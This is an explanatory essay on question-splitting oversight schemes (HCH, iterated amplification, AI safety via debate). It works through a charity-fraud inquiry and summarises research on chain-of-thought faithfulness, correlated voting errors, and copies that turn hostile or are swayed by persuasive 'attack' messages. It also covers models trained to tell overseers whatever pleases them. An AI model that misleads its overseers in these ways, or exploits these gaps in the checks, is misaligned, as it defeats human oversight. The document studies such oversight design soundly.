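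*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two standards for checking an argument. A checker with "stepwise" soundness rejects a bad argument at its first wrong step, whereas one with "overall" soundness only has to reject it somewhere. The induction requires stepwise soundness, which implies overall soundness but is not implied by it.

In formal logic, a machine can meet that standard. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) describes PROOF-R1, a training method that makes a model list the premises it used for each step. A solver then tests whether those premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If they could, the system rejects the conclusion, and later steps may not rely on it. In one example, a model concludes that Alex lacks access because managers have access and Alex isn't a manager. Both premises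 may be true, but Alex is an engineer, and engineers have access too. The solver can catch this error only because the problems come with their premises already written in formal logic, and nobody writes the premises of an inquiry report that way.

For arguments in ordinary language, *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a language model that estimates how likely a step is to follow. In its school algebra example, someone copies the equation $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ with 3/5 on the right, an error like a false leaf answer. They then multiply out to get $5x = 9x - 20$. This step fails the local check because the last number should be 21. They correctly derive $x = 5$ from that equation, so the last step would pass a local check even though its result is wrong.

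Their method, ARES, judges each step using only the claims it has already accepted. When it is unsure about a claim, it keeps the claim in some runs and drops it in others, and averages the scores. With

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, all $m$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their true averages with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 300 runs. But this guarantee covers only the sampling error. If the language model wrongly thinks that a step follows, more runs just measure the wrong opinion more precisely. On very long artificial chains, ARES scored 90.3% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, 27.6 points better than other methods. On a set of more ordinary reasoning problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 0.640, against 0.643 for showing the model the whole chain and asking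 it to judge every step at once. So judging steps in isolation helps most where errors have a long way to travel.

### What a true answer can still miss

The guarantee covers only whether the answer to the root question is true. If the charity's board really wanted to know whether the treasurer profited from the fraud, a true answer about dates is of little use to them. The induction also doesn't require every branch of the tree to matter. PROOF-R1 handles this separately. It traces the final answer's premises backwards and gives a step no credit for the correct answer if nothing in the trace relied on it.

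A bigger gap is evidence that no subquestion asked about. Suppose page 190 reports that the memo on page 73 is a forgery. The copy reading pages 181 to 200 was looking only for the dates when the treasurer learned of the fraud and when the audit began, so it would not mention the forgery. All ten pairs can still be true, yet the root is wrong to say yes. Adding a true premise can never overturn the conclusion of a mathematical proof, but it can easily overturn the conclusion of an inquiry. Strictly, the root is again at fault, because it should have asked whether anything counted against the memo.

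For a question such as whether the charity should forgive the treasurer, one could replace "true" with "what this person would endorse after thinking it over". The induction works for any property that the leaf answers have and the local checks preserve. But someone would have to show that the checks preserve this one, and it is doubtful that they do, because a person can endorse ten considerations one at a time and still not know how to weigh them against each other.

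### Finding the split or only checking it

Knowing that a good tree would be trustworthy doesn't help someone who can't build one. Shah made this distinction when he described a strong and a weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis in his comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post in which the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes his own debate game.

In the strong version, a person can either answer any question correctly or come up with subquestions whose answers they can combine into the correct answer. In the weak version, every correct answer only needs to have some tree that a person can check. The person must be able to verify each leaf answer, and each higher answer assuming its subanswers are correct. The person must also never approve a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct, which is the soundness condition from the induction.

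The report with the initials shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. Once someone has put together the memo on page 12, the staff list on page 180 and the date of the audit, anybody can check in a minute that the treasurer knew. Finding those three pieces took 223 copies and a well-chosen first question. Harth's example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together any finite list of primes and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so any prime that does is new. Most people can follow this, but few who had never seen the proof would think to ask how to build a new prime out of old ones.

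According to Shah, HCH as an ideal standard needs the strong version. So does iterated amplification, because its training data come from a person who splits questions and combines the answers. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, can rely on the weak version if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree. An honest debater states the subquestions and their answers and claims that the conclusion follows, so the judge never has to split a question. By the same reasoning, a developer needs only the weak version and a capable model if the model proposes the splits and a person checks every one. Systems that call themselves recursively already choose their own splits, which makes this arrangement more practical than it was when Shah wrote.

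Shah noted that the weak version might seem to imply the strong one, since a person could search through all possible trees until they found one that passed the check. Whether such a search counts depends on the budget. Shah has enormous trees in mind, so he takes brute force more seriously than Harth does. No developer could pay for such a search directly, so a model would have to be trained to imitate its results.

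### Statements that get easier on the way down

Harth formalized the weak version. His model has a set of statements and a function $d$ that assigns each statement a difficulty, which is how hard a particular person would find it to verify that the statement is true. Verifying a statement may be much harder than understanding it. An explanation of a statement $s$ consists of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the statement "$s_1, \dots, s_n$ imply $s$". This last statement also has a difficulty, and verifying it is the local check. Anyone who doubts $s$ therefore has to doubt something in the explanation.

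Set the scale so that a person can verify statements of difficulty up to 1 directly. The statements within reach then grow level by level:

$$D_0 = \{s : d(s) \le 1\}$$

$$D_k = D_{k-1} \cup \{s : \text{all parts of some explanation of } s \text{ are in } D_{k-1}\}$$

For the report with the initials, let 1 be whatever a person can verify in 15 minutes. The difficulties here are invented:

| Statement | Difficulty |
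|---|---|
| $s_0$: The report shows that the treasurer knew before the audit. | 50 |
| $s_1$: According to a memo of 14 January on page 12, R.K. knew. | 0.1 |
| $s_2$: R.K. is the treasurer. | 2 |
| $s_3$: The audit began on 10 May. | 0.1 |
| $s_4$: $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ imply $s_0$. | 0.5 |
| $s_5$: The staff list on page 180 gives the treasurer's initials as R.K. | 0.1 |
| $s_6$: Nobody else on the list has those initials. | 0.2 |
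| $s_7$: $s_5$ and $s_6$ imply $s_2$. | 0.6 |

The statements $s_1$ to $s_4$ explain $s_0$, and $s_5$ to $s_7$ explain $s_2$. In Harth's idealised debate, one debater gives an answer with an explanation, and an opponent points to the part that looks weakest. The debater either explains that part or stops, and when the debate stops the judge has to verify only the last statement. Here the opponent's best path is

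$$s_0\ (50) \;\to\; s_2\ (2) \;\to\; s_7\ (0.6),$$

which ends at a statement the judge can handle. So $s_2$ is in $D_1$ and $s_0$ is in $D_2$. Harth proved, by an induction on the depth of the tree, that an honest debater facing a perfect opponent can establish an answer exactly when it lies in some $D_k$. Both debaters have to be as capable as possible, since a weaker one might overlook the best explanation or point to the wrong part.

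He could not find a similar theorem for HCH. In a debate, the person acts only at the end, but in HCH the person chooses every split, and the model doesn't describe how people do that. To show what can go wrong, he set an exercise in which an answer has a great many explanations, only one of them easy. If there are a million explanations, a copy with time to look at a hundred at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the easy one, even though the answer is in $D_1$.

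The model's weak point is its requirement that the judge verify statements. Harth counts a judge who is 80% sure as having failed, which rules out many statements outside mathematics. For example, the clerk on page 12 might have meant an R.K. who never worked for the charity, which would make $s_7$ false even if it looks reasonable. Harth also points out that a statement late in a debate may make sense only to someone who has absorbed much of what came before, so even a short statement can be hard to judge.

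### Whether the pairs are the real reason

If the pairs are true and a person can see that the answer follows from them, the induction works no matter how the copy reached its answer. How the model reached its answer does matter once models do the checking, because a model that has already settled on an answer may ignore the pairs or invent some that fit. It also matters to an overseer who wants to use the stated reasoning to predict what the model will do in the next case. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer.

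Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether splitting questions helps, reported in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in a single context. In the third, which is closest to a tree, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the answers. For example, when asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it received the subanswers 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, and answered yes.

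The researchers then added a mistake to the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer to see whether the model gave that answer without mentioning the suggestion.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
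| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the answer depend more on the stated reasoning and less on the user's hint, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Subquestions in a single context made the model more susceptible to the hint, so the benefit of separate contexts came from keeping the hint away from the copies answering the subquestions. Another bias, in which the right answer to every worked example was option A, barely affected any of the three methods. Sometimes the subanswers supported more than one option and the model still picked the right one, in which case the answer should fail its local check even though it is correct.

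The gain looks smaller on newer models. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, rebuilt the method for three open models and tested it on 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. In one question, two women, one of whom uses a wheelchair, speak on a panel, and the model has to say who knew her material. The researchers measured how well the facts the explanations credited matched the facts that affected the answers. Splitting questions raised this correlation from 0.780 to 0.825, from 0.733 to 0.781 and from 0.622 to 0.717, but the margins of error were far wider than the gains. On a second measure, how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question, one of the three models got worse.

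Luo and colleagues give a convincing reason. The model still sees the whole question when it chooses the subquestions, so the wheelchair can influence what it asks even if no subanswer mentions it. The selection of subquestions can be slanted even if every pair is true and every copy is unbiased. Luo and colleagues' remedy is to find the facts that the first explanation didn't cite as reasons, delete them from the question and ask again. For one model, this reduced the number of hidden influences from twelve to six, while splitting alone did not reduce it. Models also differ in how often they acknowledge such influences. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints they had used varied by 50 percentage points across models.

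A parent may also disregard good subanswers. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models check factual claims by answering yes-or-no subquestions that together determine the verdict. The verdict matched the model's own subanswers about 70% of the time. The researchers then edited the subanswers to imply a different verdict and asked the models for a verdict again. In just under half of cases, the verdict matched the subanswers both before and after the edit. When eight of the models only had to pass the subanswers to a program that worked out the verdict, the difference almost disappeared. So when the last step is mechanical, it is better to have a program do it than the model.

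The models in that test could judge 82% of the claims without any subquestions, so they had another way to reach a verdict, and more capable models may have more such ways. In another task, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, had to trace a short program line by line and predict its output. Its prediction matched its trace 74% of the time. But the predictions made before and after an edit to the trace both matched their respective traces in only 16% of cases, presumably because the model could work out the output directly from the code.

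Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern when they altered one step of a model's reasoning, cut off the rest and made the model continue. The nine-billion-parameter model followed the altered step to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, which it usually got right, but 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning problems. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report an extreme case in which a model of the same size solved 99% of a set of logic puzzles and became more confident in the right answer when they corrupted its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier findings that reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

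This is mostly good for trees. A root that can't open the 200-page report has to use the subanswers to find the date of the memo, so its answer depends on them. That dependence isn't guaranteed, because the root still sees the original question and may have learned the verdict in training if the fraud was famous. A parent that depends on its subanswers will also follow a false one. Leaves have easy tasks by design, so any reasoning they write down is the least likely to show how they got their answers.

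Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied models that commit to an answer too early. In five small models, they could usually predict the final answer from the internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Their predictions were less accurate on logical deduction, where the models need the reasoning most. They then pushed the activations towards the wrong answer and read the reasoning the models wrote to defend it. Some models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which a local check would catch. Others made up a premise. Asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Its answer followed from that premise, so a local check would have passed it.

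## How untrue answers enter the tree, and what keeps them out

A local check can't catch a false subanswer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and the induction from the leaves assumes that no subanswer is false. The obvious source of a false subanswer is a careless answer at a leaf. Answers can also support each other in a circle, a copy may know something that it can't trace to any evidence, and a message may mislead the copy that reads it.

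### Answers that support each other

Suppose a copy has to say whether the treasurer knew of the fraud. It decides that this depends on whether the memo on page 73 is genuine, and asks another copy. The second copy reasons that only a treasurer who knew would have written such a memo, so it asks whether the treasurer knew. Whether both answers are yes or both are no, each follows from the other, so every local check passes even though no copy has looked at the report.

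A set of answers that reproduces itself like this is a fixed point, and Christiano defined HCH as a fixed point satisfying $J(Q) = R^J(Q)$. If the person passes the question on and copies the answer, then $R^J(Q) = J(Q)$ for any $J$, so the condition excludes no answers. One of cousin_it's examples is an HCH that answers that God exists but nobody can communicate the proof. This answer is particularly stable because it explains in advance why no copy can find support for it.

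A person who always writes the opposite of the oracle's answer causes the reverse problem, since neither yes nor no is consistent. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) solves this by letting the oracle sometimes answer at random. The oracle takes a program and a probability $p$, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about itself with $p = 0.5$ and outputs the opposite can then get each answer half the time, which is consistent because it also outputs 1 half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem that such an oracle always exists. There can be more than one, however. If the program copies the answer instead of reversing it, there are three consistent solutions: always 1, always 0, and half of each.

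In a tree that people run in practice, a circle uses up the budget of calls. The last copy has no calls left, so it guesses, and the copies above pass the guess up. The circle is more dangerous when a model learns from its own earlier answers. Its answer about the treasurer then depends partly on its answer about the memo, and vice versa, so a pair of wrong answers can survive every round of training.

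Kennaway suggested that Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller, in some fixed sense, than his own. If sizes are whole numbers starting at 0, every chain of questions has to end. Hugh answers questions of size 0 without help, those answers determine the answers at size 1, and so on up, which leaves only one consistent set. Kennaway saw little gain in this, since Hugh would only get what he would have worked out alone, but sooner. (For a question that would take him three million years, sooner is worth something.)

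The rule also forbids some good questions. Mathematicians, for example, often prove a theorem by proving a more general one. In the report with the initials, the root had to search all 200 pages a second time to identify R.K., which a rule based on page counts might not allow. Designers can permit the second search by defining size as the number of levels left. But the same question may then get different answers at different levels, and copies can still pass a question down unchanged until the last one guesses. The rule guarantees a single set of answers, which may still be bad.

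Demski compared HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims not yet proved. It works like a market in which many programs bet on claims, and those that bet well gain influence. In Demski's version, each trader is a strategy for answering questions and may consult the market's own answers. A reflective oracle with limited computing time finds prices at which all the bets balance, so each day's prices are already a fixed point, like HCH. But the market learns from feedback between days, whereas the person in HCH never learns a better way to split a question. Demski called HCH a freeze-frame of the longer process. He also cited a theorem that a logical inductor trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, and noted that we have no similar reassurance about HCH.

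Christiano replied that HCH relies on deliberation, while logical induction relies on trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it favours whatever the feedback rewards. He expects programs with their own goals to take over such a process and do harm a limited number of times before they lose their influence. Deliberation can preserve the aims of the person who began it, but its drawback is that "who knows if it works". Demski agreed that the market is an unhelpful design for an AI, but defended it as a model of how a rational thinker revises beliefs. Another reply asked whether a trader could consult the market at all, since an oracle with a size limit answers questions only about smaller computations. If the trader can't, the rule that prevents circularity also prevents the self-consultation Demski wanted.

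A market would help with the treasurer and the memo only if outside evidence about one of them arrived. Traders who had bet on the wrong pair of answers would then lose. Without such evidence, both pairs remain consistent.

### Answers that nobody can trace

A leaf might report that the memo on page 73 is a forgery but be unable to explain why. It may have been trained on millions of memos and detected something odd in this one's phrasing. People have knowledge like this too. If someone feels that one tower of cards is steadier than another, their best argument may be that such feelings have usually been right.

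Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable information also learns to report it correctly. Anything else is inaccessible. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking is inaccessible, even though a model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts. Similarly, a charity can check what its financial statement says more easily than how much money it has.

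A developer could train the model to report what Alice is thinking, but could only reward answers that are plausible and consistent. Christiano describes two models that would score equally well. The first puts what it has worked out about Alice into words. The second replaces every question with "What answer would make the person training me happiest?" The two give the same answers to questions that people can check. The second may be simpler to learn, because it doesn't need machinery for translating its knowledge into words. If the leaf is a model of the second kind and the root asks why the memo is a forgery, the leaf will give whichever reasons the root is most likely to believe.

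A commenter objected that Christiano's definition of accessible information is too broad. Even if a model reports uncheckable facts correctly, an overseer who can't distinguish it from a model that reports them incorrectly has no reason to trust it.

Splitting the question does not solve this, because a tree can only build answers from what its copies can see and put into words. For this reason, Christiano thinks amplification and debate probably won't be enough on their own, though he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available. *Towards formalizing universality* defines the property that would be enough, calling a question-answering system universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A universal tree would have access to the information that made the leaf suspicious of the memo.

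The root could reject every answer that comes without checkable grounds, but it would lose a lot by doing so. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option scores best on an easily checked metric. It would use up everything it couldn't measure and end up with unmaintainable code, no customer goodwill and nobody willing to work there. A milder rule lets copies answer "I don't know" or state a probability.

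"I don't know" preserves the guarantee, because an honest admission of ignorance isn't false. It also tells the parent where to spend more calls. The leaf that read about R.K. on page 12 returned "no evidence", and "I don't know who this is" would have served the root much better. To teach a model to do this, a developer might give one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then does best to answer only when

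$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 9$, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. But the developer can assign these scores only by knowing the right answers, so the training covers only questions whose answers can be checked. On other questions, a model that aims to please may claim not to know whenever the truth would be unwelcome.

Stated probabilities carry more information but are hard to combine. Suppose the root receives an 80% probability that the memo is genuine and a 90% probability that the audit came after it. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 72%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. For ten necessary facts at 95% each, the range is 50% to 95%, and it can't be narrowed without information about whether several leaves relied on the same clerk's word. The induction doesn't directly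 apply either, since it assumes the subanswers are true. So "I don't know" seems better low in the tree, where it only leads to extra calls. Probabilities are more useful at the top, where a person has to make a decision.

### One mistake in a hundred

Copies with good evidence also make mistakes. With an independent 1% chance of error each, the 111 copies in the inquiry are all right only about 33% of the time. Now suppose that three copies answer every question and the majority wins. At any one node, the probability that at least two are wrong is

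$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

The majority is then right at all 111 nodes with probability $(1 - 0.0003)^{111}$, or about 97%, at a cost of 333 calls.

This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard, that someone can tell when two answers agree, and that the vote count is always correct. Most importantly, it assumes that the three voters err independently. If they always make the same mistakes, voting won't correct them. For example, three leaves that read page 12 without information about who R.K. is will all return "no evidence".

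Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each copy's errors come from questions that fool every copy, and the rest are independent. The probability that all 111 nodes are right is then as follows:

| Errors | One vote per node | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 33% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| A tenth shared | 33% | 87% | 89% |
| All shared | 33% | 33% | 33% |

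In the middle row, the third vote buys nearly all the available improvement, because no number of extra voters can outvote an error they all make. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives a general version. If $N$ voters are each right with probability $p$ and their correctness has average correlation $\rho$, the share of right votes has variance

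$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

As $N$ grows, this falls towards $p(1-p)\rho$, which is zero only if the correlation is.

Measured correlations between models can be very high. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek make predictions about shares, and counted three voters with correlation $\rho$ as $3/(1+2\rho)$ independent ones. The correlation was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent voters of the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the correct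 answer.

A tree usually runs one model at every node, which is about the worst arrangement for keeping errors independent. Using several models helps, but it may help less each year as models become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, and also between models from the same developer.

### A million moves without an error

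Voting works extremely well on a suitable task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models working alone had mostly failed beyond five or six discs.

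MAKER used a separate call for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, this picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

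At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with the small model GPT-4.1 mini, and the system made every move correctly. In the inquiry, a lead of two would give a 98.9% chance of getting all 111 nodes right. It would take about 226 calls, because the first two votes nearly always agree, which ends the voting.

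To keep errors from coinciding, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, usually because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Discarding such answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

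One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the researchers printed, the model read a peg from the wrong end and took disc 14 to be on top when it was disc 2. Two of these answers moved disc 13 onto that peg but wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. If the positions had matched, the shared mistake would have been harder to outvote.

The puzzle is much easier to split than an open question. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to choose the next subtask. Every step had the same form, a few lines described the whole position, and there was exactly one right move, which other calls would give in the same words. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to find one, and they tested only the first at this scale. In a smaller experiment, calls also proposed and voted on ways to split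 a multiplication problem. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to a question tree, but how to split multiplication is already well known, and voting would still select a bad split if all the copies preferred it.

Open answers also rarely match word for word. One leaf's answer may be that the treasurer knew of false invoices on 3 March, and another's that the treasurer told a clerk in March to pay bogus bills. Some copy has to judge whether these are the same answer, and it can be wrong. Christiano gave an extreme case in which every copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, no vote can bring the chance of a bad answer below 1%.

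### Messages that mislead their readers

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 as a way to keep untrue answers out of the tree. He was less concerned with accidental errors than with copies that stop cooperating. He imagined himself as a helpful member of a group who, one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large enough tree will contain at least one copy with that urge.

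In his scheme, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an answer. Each then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among the most approved. If each copy has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being hostile, the chance that two or more are hostile is only about $3\varepsilon^2$, which is tiny if $\varepsilon$ is small. If exactly one is hostile, the two honest copies need to recognise good proposals somewhat better than chance, and repeating the procedure can then reduce the risk further.

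This works only if the copies are about equally able. A hostile copy that is much cleverer than the others may steer them towards whichever honest proposal has a flaw they can't see. The chance that at least one of three copies is hostile is about $3\varepsilon$, so the scheme could then be worse than a single copy. The discussion also takes time that the copies would otherwise spend on the question.

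A commenter pointed out that voting also makes things worse on questions that copies usually get wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Copies may fail because of the message they are shown. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group. Showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. He calls such a message an attack, and security amplification is the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members.

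His solution is to break messages into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To define simple, he imagines asking a well-meaning person to make up a question at random. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that they produce question $Q$, its complexity is $-\log \mu(Q)$, so unlikely questions are complex. Half the time, the person thinks of a question, splits it into $N$ subquestions and picks one of those. A subquestion $Q'$ that arises from the questions $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ therefore has a probability of at least

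$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

If more than $2N$ equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, it is more probable than any of them, and so simpler. For example, "When did it happen?" comes up in questions about both the causes of the Great Depression and the consequences of the Spanish flu. In the inquiry, with ten subquestions per copy, more than 20 such parent questions would be enough. Christiano hopes the tree can break everything down into questions simpler than the simplest attack, though he doubts that this is the right definition of complexity.

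He would feel fairly safe if copies saw only about $10^8$ different questions, and unsafe at $10^{30}$. He estimates that ten people could test two million questions a year, so covering $10^8$ would take them 50 years. But he thinks that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance.

These limits leave room for very little text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^8$ possible pairs of words and $10^{28}$ sequences of seven. Ordinary English is more predictable, so $10^8$ possibilities allow perhaps ten words. Copies can pass longer texts as pointers without opening them, but no copy reads a whole paragraph. Wei Dai uses translation as an example of a skill the tree can lose this way. French speakers can translate a sentence they see whole but can't explain everything they are doing, so the skill disappears when each copy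 sees only a word or two. Christiano accepts that the tree may eventually have no knowledge of French and recommend a dictionary. He hopes it can still learn when to rely on outside experts, including human translators.

Small messages may not protect the group anyway. One critic noted that the copies can together run any computer program. An input could therefore lead them to carry out a harmful one, with each copy doing a harmless step. Christiano later wrote that breaking up messages can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. He also described an argument that convinces a copy, whose outline convinces a copy that checks the reasoning, and so on at every level. He wasn't sure whether such an argument should count as an attack or simply as a good argument. (An obfuscated argument, whose false step nobody can feasibly find, is a separate difficulty.)

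Wentworth worries that a large tree could select for persuasive ideas, even if everyone in it is trying to help. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument is catchy, the copy's parent passes it up, whether or not it is true. Parents choose among such messages at every level, so the ones that reach the root are those that spread best.

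A made-up example shows how strong this selection can be. A tree with ten levels and ten questions per copy has a billion leaves. If one leaf in a million sends such a message, 1,000 leaves send one, and each message has to get past eight copies to reach the root. If each copy passes on half of the messages it receives, about four reach the root. If each passes on a tenth, the chance that even one does is about one in 100,000. So the outcome depends far more on how critically the parents read than on how many bad messages the leaves send. In the inquiry, which has three levels, a message has to get past only one copy, but only 100 leaves can send one.

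When Collman asked whether regular experiments would help, Wentworth said they would make him much more optimistic. Christiano also takes the worry seriously, and thinks the group might select for patterns of behaviour that pursue goals of their own. He thinks applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups could probably prevent this, though he finds the matter "pretty complicated and confusing". He also fears that harmless questions can add up to something harmful. If one copy describes what the user wants and another finds the action that best satisfies the description, the group will optimise for the description, including any mistakes in it.

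In the inquiry, the root could protect itself by accepting only a date and a page number from each copy. A copy then couldn't send an urgent appeal, and the root could send another copy to check the page. But a copy also couldn't report that, according to page 190, the memo is a forgery.

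## Checking an argument whose flaw is hard to find

A model rewarded for overturning the tree's answer would report the forgery on page 190 even if nobody had asked about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this incentive by training two models to argue in a zero-sum game in front of a person, who decides which model has said the most useful true things.

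### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues call the models Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice answers that the treasurer knew of the fraud before the audit. She gives three subclaims: the memo on page 73 is genuine, it shows that the treasurer knew on 3 March, and the audit began on 10 May. Bob contests the first subclaim and quotes page 190. Alice has to defend the subclaim with further ones, perhaps that page 190 is about a different memo, and Bob contests one of those. They continue until the judge can settle the disagreement by reading a page or two. If Bob is right on that last point, he wins the debate, even if everything else Alice said was true.

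The judge follows only one path from the root to a leaf. In a tree the size of the written Riemann proof, Bob would make five choices and the judge would read two pages out of 60,000. One path can be evidence about the whole tree because Bob has a strong incentive to head for its weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't judge a single move by a strong program, but if two copies of the program play the game out from there, the novice can count the score.

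Unlike in an ordinary discussion, a debater should lose for switching to a new answer instead of attacking the opponent's. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the fast service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

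Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. In a reply to Demski's question *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Christiano explained that HCH with X minutes per person can work out the best play in a debate whose judge has X minutes, and that such a judge can decide a debate about what HCH would say. His instructions for the judge also resemble a local check: when Bob does not challenge a statement, the judge assumes that Alice could have defended it in the time left. But the person in a debate never has to split a question, so Shah thought the weak version of factored cognition could be enough for debate.

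### Counting primes

To see how far a limited judge could reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. If $H$ answers question $q$ alone, it can solve only problems in P. If Alice may first make a statement $x_0$ for $H$ to check, it can solve problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. With Bob replying and the two taking turns, Alice wins under perfect play exactly when

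$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

That is, she can choose an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until $H$ accepts. If the number of turns may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

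One of their examples is counting primes. Six of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to that half and Alice splits it again:

| Range Bob picks | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 (the original claim) | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
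| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The last claim is that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Bob needed four choices for 16 numbers, and he would need only 100 for $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) numbers. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test one number.

But Bob has to know which half contains the error, and with $10^{30}$ numbers, finding it may take more computing than is possible. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

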